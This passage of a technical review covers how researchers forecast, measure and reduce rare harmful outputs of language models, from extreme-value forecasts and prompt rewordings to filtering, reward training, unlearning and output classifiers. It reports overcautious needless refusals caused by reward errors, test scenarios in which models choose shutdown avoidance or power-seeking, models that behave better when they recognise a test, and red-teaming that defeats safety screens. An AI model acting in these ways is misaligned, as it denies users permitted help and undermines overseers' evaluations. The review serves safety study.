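4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares: ln(share) = aψ + b.
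5. For a deployment of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert back with q = e^(−e^(−ψ)). The result is the forecast worst-prompt risk.

(The paper prints a minus sign before b in the last step, but this doesn't follow from its previous equation.)

An invented example shows how steeply the forecast can rise. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁸, and all ten lie exactly on a line. Then −ln q halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, just as it halves between the tenth riskiest prompt and the riskiest. The forecast worst-prompt risk therefore rises from 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts to 1 in 100 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for 100,000.

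If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts, all the answers would almost certainly have been harmless. Averaging the measured probabilities of harm would also understate the risk. The average is about 1 in 9 million, which implies about a 1% chance of at least one harmful answer to 100,000 prompts. The fitted line gives a chance of a little over 40%, nearly all of it from prompts riskier than any in the test.

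The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approximately follows one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, by analogy with training, where a model's penalty on new text falls along a similar curve as developers use more computing power. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and the true curve could bend beyond the range that the test prompts cover.

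### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They discarded prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. In the main tests, they calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both were to produce one fixed harmful sentence in response to each prompt. They could then make a forecast from a few hundred prompts and check it against tens of thousands of others.

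The baseline, a log-normal method, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Ordinary prompts mostly determine that fit, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten riskiest prompts. The table gives errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
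| Average error, behaviour frequency (1,000 test prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Average error, aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-prompt forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Errors of 1.7 and 2.4 orders of magnitude are factors of about 50 and 250. The share of forecasts that were too low matters for safety because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues point out that both methods are biased, since an unbiased method's forecasts would be too low about half of the time.

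The Gumbel method's average error for worst-prompt risk fell from about 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method's error barely changed. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the settings, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts of worst-prompt risk were that close. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Many of those misses may not have mattered, because the forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average. For example, forecasting one in a billion when the actual probability is one in a trillion is an error of three orders of magnitude, but it would not change any practical decision.

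The methods differed most on behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when no test prompt exceeded the threshold, so the behaviour being forecast had not yet appeared in testing. The log-normal forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 10,000, because a small error in estimating the extreme scores leads to a huge error in estimating how often they occur.

To estimate aggregate risk, the researchers simulated up to 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000. The aggregate risk was sometimes high even though no single prompt was very risky, as in the one-in-a-million example.

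Because a fixed sentence misses other wordings, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 or 500 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for key words. The average error for worst-prompt risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce the key word in more than half of its answers. These figures are much better than the main result but not directly comparable with it, because a tester who samples 100 answers can't observe a nonzero rate below 1%, which leaves far less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

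The method also worked on prompts that weren't attacks. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Its advantage was smaller on the questions where a forecast was most useful, those where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5. The average errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. A model may also act differently in an open-ended task than it does when choosing between two written options.

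### The distance between test and deployment

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 prompts to a service that handles a billion would span six orders of magnitude. The researchers expect the method to extend that far, but checking it would require generating a billion prompts. In a related experiment, which used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, the method tended to overestimate slightly, and the overestimates grew the further ahead it forecast.

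The line is also fitted to only ten points, so the forecast depends on which prompts are in the test set. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error.

A more serious limitation is that the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts after seeing what fails. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small public trial, and repeating the forecast after release as new prompts arrive. That would correct for gradual change, but it couldn't predict harm from a kind of prompt that nobody had sent before.

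### Rewording a request

A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change its risk of eliciting harmful output. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword each of 309 harmful StrongREJECT requests 25 times without using tricks to get around refusals. They then estimated each wording's elicitation probability by importance sampling. Many rewordings shifted the risk by several orders of magnitude.

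The riskiest rewording of the request for which Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful outputs was 5 in a trillion raised that estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewording the same request raised the estimate from zero to as much as 14%. The lowest estimates may be much too low, but that can't explain the high rates for the riskiest rewordings.

The researchers confirmed the pattern by ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk.

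| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it doesn't describe a typical rewording. Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. One dropped the mention of tricking a company, which makes the request easier to read as legitimate. A shift in risk may therefore sometimes reflect a change in what the user is asking, although Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent in meaning.

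Testing a single wording can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of a request's overall rate of harmful outputs. Suppose people used Phi-4's original wording and its 25 rewordings equally often, and only the riskiest had a noticeable rate. The average rate would be 1.5 in 1,000 divided by 26, or about 1 in 17,000. A tester who tried only the original would estimate 5 in a trillion, and one who tried only the riskiest would estimate 1.5 in 1,000. To estimate the rate users encounter, a tester has to sample wordings in proportion to how often people use them.

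Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk of wordings they had set aside. Let F(τ) be the share of tested wordings with an elicitation probability of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of tested wordings exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new wordings exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The researchers used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to estimate F and found that the formula reliably predicted the other 70%.

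Each request has 25 rewordings, so a random split puts some wordings of nearly every request in both groups. The test therefore shows that known wordings predict new wordings of the same requests, which is easier than predicting new requests. The formula also cannot account for wordings riskier than any in the test. If no tested wording exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. Jones and colleagues avoid this by fitting a line, which requires assuming a shape for the tail. The two approaches could be combined, since importance sampling gives better estimates of elicitation probabilities than a fixed sentence does.

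### Estimating one rare token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler problem in which they could check very small probabilities. They asked how often a random input would make the model choose one particular token. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments, in which each token was independent of the others. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 for each model and kind of input. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With so few runs, plain sampling would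 nearly always find no examples and estimate zero.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target token, then reweighted them by importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the target's score. The other changed inputs one token at a time, which let it find tokens that mattered only in combination. This second method did better on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on such combinations.

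Two other methods ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded its internal activations or output scores, and extrapolated to the rare event, without searching for an input that produced the target token. The better one split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent, so it could pair any first part with any second part. From 65,000 real activations, it made more than 4 billion artificial ones and counted how many would produce the target token. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

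Both search methods outperformed both extrapolation methods. The artificial-pairs method came next, and the bell-curve method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate, which is effectively what plain sampling does here.

Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because a search fails when the harmful inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. No search would find an input for a given output, but treating the outputs as random gives that output's probability. A search would also struggle with a language model that behaved harmfully only after a secret password, though it is less clear that the model's activations on ordinary inputs would reveal the risk.

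The setting differs greatly from real chatbot use. The tokens in real prompts depend on one another. Harmful answers usually span many tokens and take many forms, whereas a developer worried about a single token could block it.

### Choosing which error to avoid

The ranking of these methods also depends on how researchers score their mistakes. For a true probability q and an estimate r, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

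q/r − ln(q/r) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often return. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

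The 2026 paper replaces this with a family of penalties:

∫ from q to r of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when r is zero. The parameter α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one that is ten times too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's penalty.

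The paper introduces another estimation method, which starts with many activations typical of ordinary inputs. It discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies and slightly alters the rest, and repeats this until the activations produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fraction that survives each round. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, for example, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

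On the same small models and inputs, the new method did best under the balanced penalty for the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with the artificial-pairs method for the two-layer model. When the penalty was much larger for underestimates, the artificial-pairs method did better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is possible might prefer that bias, though one who has to investigate every alarm would like it less.

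Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so chance alone gives its reference value a typical error of about 48%. The new method also alters activations directly, and some altered activations may not correspond to any possible text. The researchers present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a guarantee of safety.

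### Rates in real traffic

A developer with access to users' conversations can measure harmful outputs on the prompts people send. In *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI has a new model continue past ChatGPT conversations before release, and counts undesired behaviour in the results to forecast how often it will occur. After release, OpenAI compares the forecast with the rate in real traffic.

OpenAI tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including lying about the use of tools and writing disallowed sexual content. The data came from the reasoning models in its GPT-5 series and covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations. Each rate is the number of turns, or steps in a conversation, that show the behaviour per 100,000 turns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, plots forecast against actual rates on axes marked from 1 in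 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, a service that handled a billion turns a day would produce 10,000 undesired outputs in that time. Not all of them would harm anyone, since a lie about using a tool may have no consequences.

The news site AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations. If each replay produced one new answer, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 13 times, enough for a rough estimate. But a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would add about 130 false alarms to those 13 real cases. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10 million would have about an 88% chance of not appearing. Replaying traffic gives realistic prompts, but rare-event methods are still necessary.

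In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted whether each category's rate would rise or fall. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, a LessWrong post about the research, reports 92% accuracy for categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. Predicting the direction is a weak test, because a forecast that a rate would rise from 2 to 3 per 100,000 would count as correct even if the rate rose to 50.

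The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports more mixed results across all categories, especially when simulation was compared with a baseline that reused the previous model's rate. That baseline is hard to beat when a behaviour's rate stays the same. Simulation is more useful when a new model behaves differently, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

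Replayed conversations also look less like tests than ordinary evaluations do, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. The Daily Pac reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as resembling an evaluation. It classified almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, that way.

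Outsiders can't see OpenAI's traffic, but they may be able to approximate it with public data. OpenAI repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations two to three years older than the traffic OpenAI was trying to predict. The forecasts were surprisingly accurate overall, but they were worst for technical tasks and agents, where use has changed most since WildChat was collected. This is direct evidence about the effect of a shift in prompts, which Jones and colleagues did not test. It suggests that old prompts remain informative only where people still use models as they did then.

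### Users in distress are not harmful outputs

Some widely quoted figures about ChatGPT measure what users write, not how often the model's replies are harmful. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports, from OpenAI's own analysis, that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Those conversations could include many harmful replies or none.

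| Figure | What OpenAI counted | Compared with | A rate of harmful outputs in traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 per 100,000 | Turns with a tracked undesired behaviour | All turns studied | Yes, for a broad meaning of harm |
| 0.15% | Users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | No, it counts users |
| 65–80% reduction | Responses short of the desired behaviour | The level before an update | No, only a relative change |
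| 91% | Responses that followed the rules | Test prompts about suicide | No, it is a test score |

The third figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes an update made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The reduction concerns the model's outputs, but a percentage reduction doesn't give the rate. A fall of 80% could be from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000.

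The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of test responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related prompts and from 27% to 92% for prompts related to psychosis. The test prompts don't represent what the 1.2 million users write, so the 9% failure rate on suicide-related prompts doesn't imply that about 108,000 of those users receive a bad answer each week. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health evaluations around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. To find the real number, OpenAI would have to judge a random sample of answers from the conversations of users in distress.

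## Reducing harmful outputs through training data and post-training

Developers can make a model less likely to produce harmful outputs by filtering or labeling the pretraining text, rewarding better answers in post-training, or training the finished model to forget particular content. Each method works much better on some kinds of harm than on others, and none makes harmful outputs impossible.

### Filtering the training text

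In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

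The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology that overlaps with dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model scored each answer without being shown the others. Guessing gets about 25% on both versions.

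| | No filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology questions, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Some of the small loss in general knowledge may have come from documents the filter removed needlessly. Its terms included "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", and in one test only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. When a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training, the general score was 44.8%.

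Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless page may contain a few harmful lines and models can learn from short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from short quotations in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With document filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

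Filtering depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get at the scale of pretraining data, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Developers can also train a model to be worse at a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, restoring the missing knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

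These experiments measured what the models knew or could relearn. They didn't count harmful answers to ordinary questions, so they can't show how much filtering reduces a rate of one in a million.

### Harm that no document contains

Filtering the training data can't prevent harms that arise when the model recombines text from correct documents, such as a wrong dose of drug X. Removing some of those documents might even make the mistake more common, because the training data would contain fewer examples that link drug X to 5 mg.

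Removing knowledge from a model can also cause harm. On common medical questions, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models gave answers that were ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. That is useful for withholding knowledge from an attacker, but a patient would get worse advice unless the model declined to answer. A filter for instructions on making toxic gas might also delete warnings not to mix bleach with vinegar, because pages with these warnings often explain what gas the mixture produces.

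A model may also infer a fact that the filter has removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, models fine-tuned only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. The paper tested only fine-tuning on narrow tasks, so it doesn't show how often this happens in pretraining on filtered text. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that safe data can support a harmful task even after complete filtering.

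Filtering the training data also does not stop a model from using harmful information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### Labelling text instead of removing it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the undesirable text and labelled it. In their toxicity experiment, a classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict text that followed either marker. To generate text, the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker.

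For an exact model, labelling and filtering the same pieces of text would give the same result, because both lead to the distribution of text that the classifier accepts. The classifier's mistakes then limit the improvement. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 texts is harmful, and that the classifier accepts 5% of the harmful texts and 99% of the harmless ones. The share of harmful texts among those it accepts is

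(0.001 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.99),

or about 1 in 20,000. The remaining harmful texts are probably the ones that look most harmless.

Real models do not match the distribution of their training text exactly. A model that trains on labelled text can still learn vocabulary and facts from the bad examples. Korbak and colleagues used models with 124 million parameters and scored 4,096 samples from each. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with labels. The scores of the most toxic samples were also about ten times lower with labels. Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted text in all three of their tasks, but in two of them it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

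O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge and less well for tendencies such as toxicity. They cite two other studies from 2025 in which models pretrained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training, perhaps because a model needs to train on toxic text to recognise it. The earlier toxicity results came from models without later safety training, so they don't contradict this. Rathi and Radford found no such problem with medical knowledge, and their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

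### Reward training with a penalty

Post-training often uses a reward model, which gives each answer x a score r(x) that estimates how much people would like it. Training the assistant only to raise this score tends to produce repetitive or degenerate text, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average of r(x) − β × D(p‖p₀),

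where p₀ is the starting distribution, p is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. D(p‖p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(x | c) / p₀(x | c)) over answers drawn from p. The best possible distribution is

p*(x | c) = p₀(x | c) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p* into the first expression, which then becomes β ln Z − β × D(p‖p*). Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when p = p*.

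Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward 10β lower than every other answer's. Its weight is multiplied by e^(−10), or about 0.000045, so after rescaling its probability is about 1 in 22 million. A model that answered a billion such prompts would still give the harmful answer about 45 times. The table also includes a prompt to which the starting model gives a harmful answer half the time.

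| Reward below the other answers | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 3.7 |
| 5β | 1 in 148,000 | 1 in 149 |
| 10β | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20β | 1 in 485 billion | 1 in 485 million |

No finite reward brings the probability to zero while β is above zero. A smaller β suppresses low-scoring answers more strongly, but it also lets the model move further towards any answer that the reward model scores too highly.

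Under the formula, training also reduces only the harms that the reward model penalises. If it gives the answers "5 mg" and "50 mg" the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If it gives the wrong answer a reward just β higher, perhaps for its confident tone, the odds of that answer relative to the correct one rise by a factor of 2.7.

### Harm too rare to train against

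In practice, training approaches the ideal distribution by trial and error. The model generates answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of those with high rewards and lowers that of the others. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that training directly penalises a bad answer only if the model produces it. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, sampling one answer to each of 20,000 prompts has about a 2% chance of producing any harmful answers. Training can only indirectly lower the probability of an answer that never appears, for example by penalising a similar one.

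Zhao and colleagues tested standard reward training on DistilGPT2, a small model, using the single prompt "This man is a". They limited the output to two tokens so that they could calculate the exact probability that it contained any of a list of bad words, mostly swear words. The training reduced that probability quickly at first, but only slightly after that.

Their own method trains a second model to produce low-scoring answers, then lowers the probability of those answers in the main model. The second model has much the same role as the shifted model in importance sampling. The probability of bad words kept falling, to a much lower level than with standard training. The average reward was nearly the same for both methods, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the difference.

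The method also gave a better balance between average reward and bad outputs in models with 135 million and about one billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested it on larger models. They expect it to be harder to use on a model that is already well trained, because the second model would have few bad answers to learn from. They also warn that the second model is in a sense trained to be harmful, so a capable version could do damage if somebody stole or released it.

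### Lower averages and the worst prompts

Some prompts can remain dangerous even when training lowers the average rate of harmful outputs. Even ideal reward training leaves large differences between prompts. With a reward gap of 10β, a prompt that produced harmful outputs 1 time in 2 before training does so 1 time in 22,000 afterward, about a thousand times the rate of a prompt that started at 1 in 1,000. Real training can leave larger differences, because its effect may not carry over to prompts unlike those used in training.

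Korbak and colleagues tested this by having another language model write hostile prompts over ten rounds, each time building on the prompts that had worked best. After the last round, the model trained with labels still scored up to ten times lower than an ordinary model for toxicity and for revealing personal information, so the improvement wasn't confined to easy prompts. However, the scores kept rising with no clear plateau, so the tests didn't establish how bad the worst prompt would be. A developer has to estimate that risk separately, and again after training.

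### Unlearning and repeated sampling

Unlearning usually starts with a set of texts to forget and a set to retain. Training makes the first set less probable and is meant to preserve the model's performance on the second. Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which can miss content that sampling would reveal.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often forgotten content returns when somebody asks the same question k times. They drew 200 answers to each question and scored them for leaked content, then calculated the expected highest score among k answers. If each score is 0 or 1, and c of the n answers leak, the estimate for one question is

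1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, if only 2 of 200 answers leak, a random selection of 100 has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them.

The table shows results on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with plain sampling at a temperature of 1. The researchers used another model to judge whether each response implied the correct answer. NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE-GradDiff are unlearning methods, and the researchers developed RULE-GradDiff themselves.

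| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the texts | 0.169 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that most unlearning gives only an illusion of forgetting. The last row complicates that conclusion, because the retrained model never saw the texts and still scored 0.622 with 128 answers. Many of its successes must be lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge. For instance, one question asks what field an author's books are about, and a model can guess many different fields in 128 attempts.

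The retrained model is therefore a fairer target than a score of zero. NPO closed about 69% of the gap between the original model and the retrained one with one answer, and about 53% with 128 answers. Repeated sampling revealed leftover knowledge, but much less than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

RULE-GradDiff samples the model repeatedly during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the set of texts to forget. Like the method of Zhao and colleagues, it searches for rare bad outputs instead of waiting for them to appear. Its score is far below the retrained model's, which suggests that the model learned to avoid the correct answers, even as guesses. The model also performed well on the material it was meant to retain. A version for news articles was less successful. Its word-overlap score for the best of 16 answers was 0.50, only slightly below BLUR-NPO's 0.54.

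Decoding settings also mattered. With top-p at 0.2, which allows only the most probable tokens, extra attempts revealed little more, even at a temperature of 1. A company that runs its own model can choose such a setting, but it can't impose it on people who download the weights.

People who download a model can also train it further. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using harmful facts supplied in the prompt. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and also put the answer in the prompt.

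### Costs of a narrower distribution

Methods that suppress harmful answers can also suppress harmless ones. Suppose two good answers are equally probable before training, and the reward model prefers one by 2β. Ideal reward training gives the preferred answer a probability of 88% and the other 12%. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, labels somewhat reduced the variety of words and filtering reduced it less, but neither caused a collapse.

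Needless refusals can arise in the same way. Suppose a model gives a helpful answer to an innocent question about bleach 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. If the reward model misclassifies the helpful answer as dangerous and scores it 5β below the refusal, the share of refusals rises to 60% under the formula.

Unlearning can also go too far. Reisizadeh and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a seven-billion-parameter model, then added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to the choices in a test. The model picked it more than 90% of the time. When it had to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish, which received the best possible leakage score, zero. Evaluators therefore need to test whether the answers make sense as well as whether they leak knowledge.

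These drawbacks may affect speakers of some dialects more than others. If a toxicity filter wrongly removes 2% of harmless text in most dialects but 20% in one, the model may understand speakers of that dialect less well. If labelling makes similar mistakes, a model that starts from the "good" marker would use the dialect less often. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias in content moderation among the difficulties of filtering, but they didn't measure its effect in their own models. They cite a 2021 paper by Albert Xu and colleagues on the risk that detoxifying models marginalises minority voices. Developers could check for this bias before pretraining by having speakers of each dialect review a sample of the text that the filter removes.

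## Screening samples and limiting their probability

Training makes harmful outputs rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so developers can also check each answer before a user sees it. These checks apply to the whole answer, while truncation removes unlikely tokens one at a time. If an answer fails, the system can draw another or abstain.

### Classifiers and the base rate

The simplest check is a classifier that screens every answer. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, and that the classifier blocks 99% of the harmful answers and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it would give these results:

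| | Total | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

The classifier reduces the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million, but it also blocks about 50 harmless answers for every harmful one.

That ratio depends on how rare harmful answers are. If 1 in 100 answers were harmful, the same classifier would block one harmless answer for every two harmful ones. If post-training had reduced the rate to one in a million, it would block about 5,000 harmless answers for each harmful one. Screening therefore blocks more harmless answers per harmful one when the other safeguards work well.

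The 99% catch rate is also an average. Suppose that 98 of the 100 harmful answers are of familiar kinds and the classifier catches them all, while the other two are unusual and it catches only one. If a prompt elicits only the unusual kind of harmful answer, the classifier halves the risk instead of cutting it by 99%.

Misses are likely to cluster in this way because a classifier learns from examples. Similarly, Liu (2026) reports in *LLMs as a Jury* that models trained to score solutions to mathematical problems transfer poorly to other subjects. The harmful answers that survive post-training may also be the ones the reward model failed to recognise, and a classifier trained on similar labels may overlook them too. A developer who used the same classifier to screen answers and to judge the delivered ones would find no harmful answers among them, however many the classifier had missed.

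A second classifier helps only if it catches some of the harmful answers that the first one misses. If two classifiers each missed 1% of harmful answers, and their misses were independent, both would miss only 1 harmful answer in 10,000.

### Rates for a deployed classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a screen that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from Claude's internal activations as it writes. If the score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. The researchers found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with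 a classifier worked better.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a shadow deployment of the screen on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the screen scored traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the screen flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. If every flagged query was harmless, the false-alarm rate was 1 in 2,000, a tenth of the rate in the example above. But the figure doesn't show how many flags were correct. If 1 in 10,000 queries had led to a harmful answer and the screen had caught them all, one in five flags would have been correct.

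Anthropic also says that its newer system's refusal rate was 87% lower than the first system's 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured that 0.38% as an increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The newer paper reports a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation on production traffic. Compared with that figure, the newer system's rate would be about a third lower. The reduction in extra computation is clearer, from 23.7% to about 1%.

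Testers also made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new screen and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give the screen's miss rate, because the testers were looking for methods that work, and one method could produce many harmful answers.

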